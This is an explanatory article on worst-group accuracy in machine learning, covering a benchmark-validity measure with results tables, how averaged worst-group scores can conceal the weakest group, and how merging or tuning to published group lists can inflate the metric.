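K = log(likelihood of the worst group's correct answers under the reweighted model / their likelihood under the ordinary model)

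A high K means the shortcut is a large part of the problem. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ has −0.47, so the two benchmarks pose different problems and we shouldn't expect the same methods to do best on both. As a check, Bell and colleagues made a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K was also 1.32.

In the table, the spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The "agreement" column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others declines as their K values move apart, so a higher number is better.

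| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement | Meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | Yes |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | Yes |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Yes |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | No |
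| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | No |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | No |

The urban copy of Waterbirds and a set of coloured digits also met the requirements, and Bell and colleagues treat NICO++ as valid. ImageNetBG failed all three requirements. Its photographs have no background labels, so its "groups" are just the kinds of object. MultiNLI and the test of animals and plants failed only the third requirement.

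In an earlier comparison, Group DRO's lead over discarding data came entirely from MultiNLI. If MultiNLI is a poor test of spurious correlations, that lead is less impressive. But Bell and colleagues used one kind of network for images and another for text, and they note that K isn't comparable between the two. MultiNLI may therefore have failed the third requirement partly because most of the other benchmarks use images.

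They advise calculating K for one's own data, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that does best there. They tested this on eight datasets against using the method with the best average over all valid benchmarks. Their approach did better on five datasets, tied on one and did worse on two, with a large gap on MetaShift (72.3% against 80.0%). Mean worst-group accuracy over the eight datasets was 71.8% with their approach and 72.3% with the best method on average. The evidence for excluding invalid benchmarks is a little stronger, since excluding them improved the choice of method on six of nine datasets.

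A company still has reason to measure the worst-group score of its own service. Benchmarks give conflicting results about which training method will work on other data, but a company that tests its own system on its own users' queries doesn't need the result to carry over. It can also compare several methods directly. Simple reweighting, resampling and Group DRO would be sensible candidates, because they did consistently well across Bell and colleagues' benchmarks.

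### One name for different quantities

Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy in any group, as in the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), but some papers use the name differently. On ImageNetBG, for example, it is the lowest accuracy in any answer class.

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) study models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a person in a census earns more than $50,000. For each attribute, such as sex, they form four groups from its two values and the two possible answers, and find the lowest accuracy among the groups. They then average these minimums over the attributes, following Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced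 Tabular Data*.

Such an average can conceal the worst case, as these invented results for two classifiers show.

| Lowest accuracy by | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 45% | 65% |
| Race | 78% | 66% |
| Sex | 81% | 67% |
| Average of the three | 68% | 66% |
| Lowest of all | 45% | 65% |

The first classifier has the higher averaged score even though its worst group does 20 points worse.

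Kim and colleagues average their worst-group scores again across datasets. The main version of their method averages 72.6% over five datasets, compared with 47.9% for the original model, and each of these averages combines 16 separate minimums. The gain is probably real, because the score rose by at least 14 points on every dataset. But the lowest of the five dataset scores is 60.4%, so the worst single group scores 60.4% or lower.

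In a second test, on census data from three states, the mean score rose from 66.8% to 71.1%, even though the Massachusetts score fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. Arizona and Michigan, which started much lower, gained 10.5 and 8.4 points. Many people would accept this trade-off, but they would need to see the separate state scores to know about it.

Treating attributes one at a time also misses poor performance on groups that combine attributes, such as women of one race. However, the averaged score doesn't depend on a single small group, and it lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Kim and colleagues also state their formula. Giving the score a clearer name, such as "mean of the worst scores by attribute", and listing the separate minimums would keep these advantages and avoid the confusion.

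### When the list of groups becomes a target

Once a list of groups is public, a developer can raise the worst-group score without improving the system. Merging a weak group with a stronger one is enough, because the new group's accuracy lies between the two. The table shows how different lists would affect the scores of systems A and B.

| Groups in the report | Worst-group score of A | Worst-group score of B |
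|---|---|---|
| The original four | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Irrelevant information merged with three steps | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Irrelevant information left out | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Two steps, and everything else | 92.0% | 90.0% |

With the last list, A even appears to have the better worst group. Researchers often merge or drop small groups because the results are too noisy, as Herlihy and colleagues noted, but this affects the score in the same way as if they had done it dishonestly.

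Developers can also tune a system to the listed groups, which is standard practice in research. Idrissi and colleagues point out that every method they compared needs group labels on the validation data to choose a model, even the methods that train without such labels. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to performance on unlisted groups. Gourabathina and colleagues saw a sign of this when they tuned classifiers for groups defined by race and then found less dependable results for combinations of race and gender.

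These cases involve ordinary tuning, not developers manipulating a list of groups to improve their scores. They show that the score is vulnerable, but not how often anyone exploits this.

Tuning to a list of groups can also be what users need. If the groups are real customers and the final test uses fresh queries, a higher score means the worst-served customers get better answers. Groups not on the list can benefit too. Kim and colleagues chose their models using groups found by a clustering program, then tested them on groups defined by recorded attributes, and the averaged worst-group score still rose on all five main datasets.

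A developer can make the score harder to game by settling the list of groups before testing and having someone else keep a few groups secret. Publishing the size and accuracy of every original group, including those too small for firm conclusions, also lets readers see the effect of any merger. For example, readers can work out from the four original rows for A that the 70% combines 80% on 100 queries with 50% on 50.
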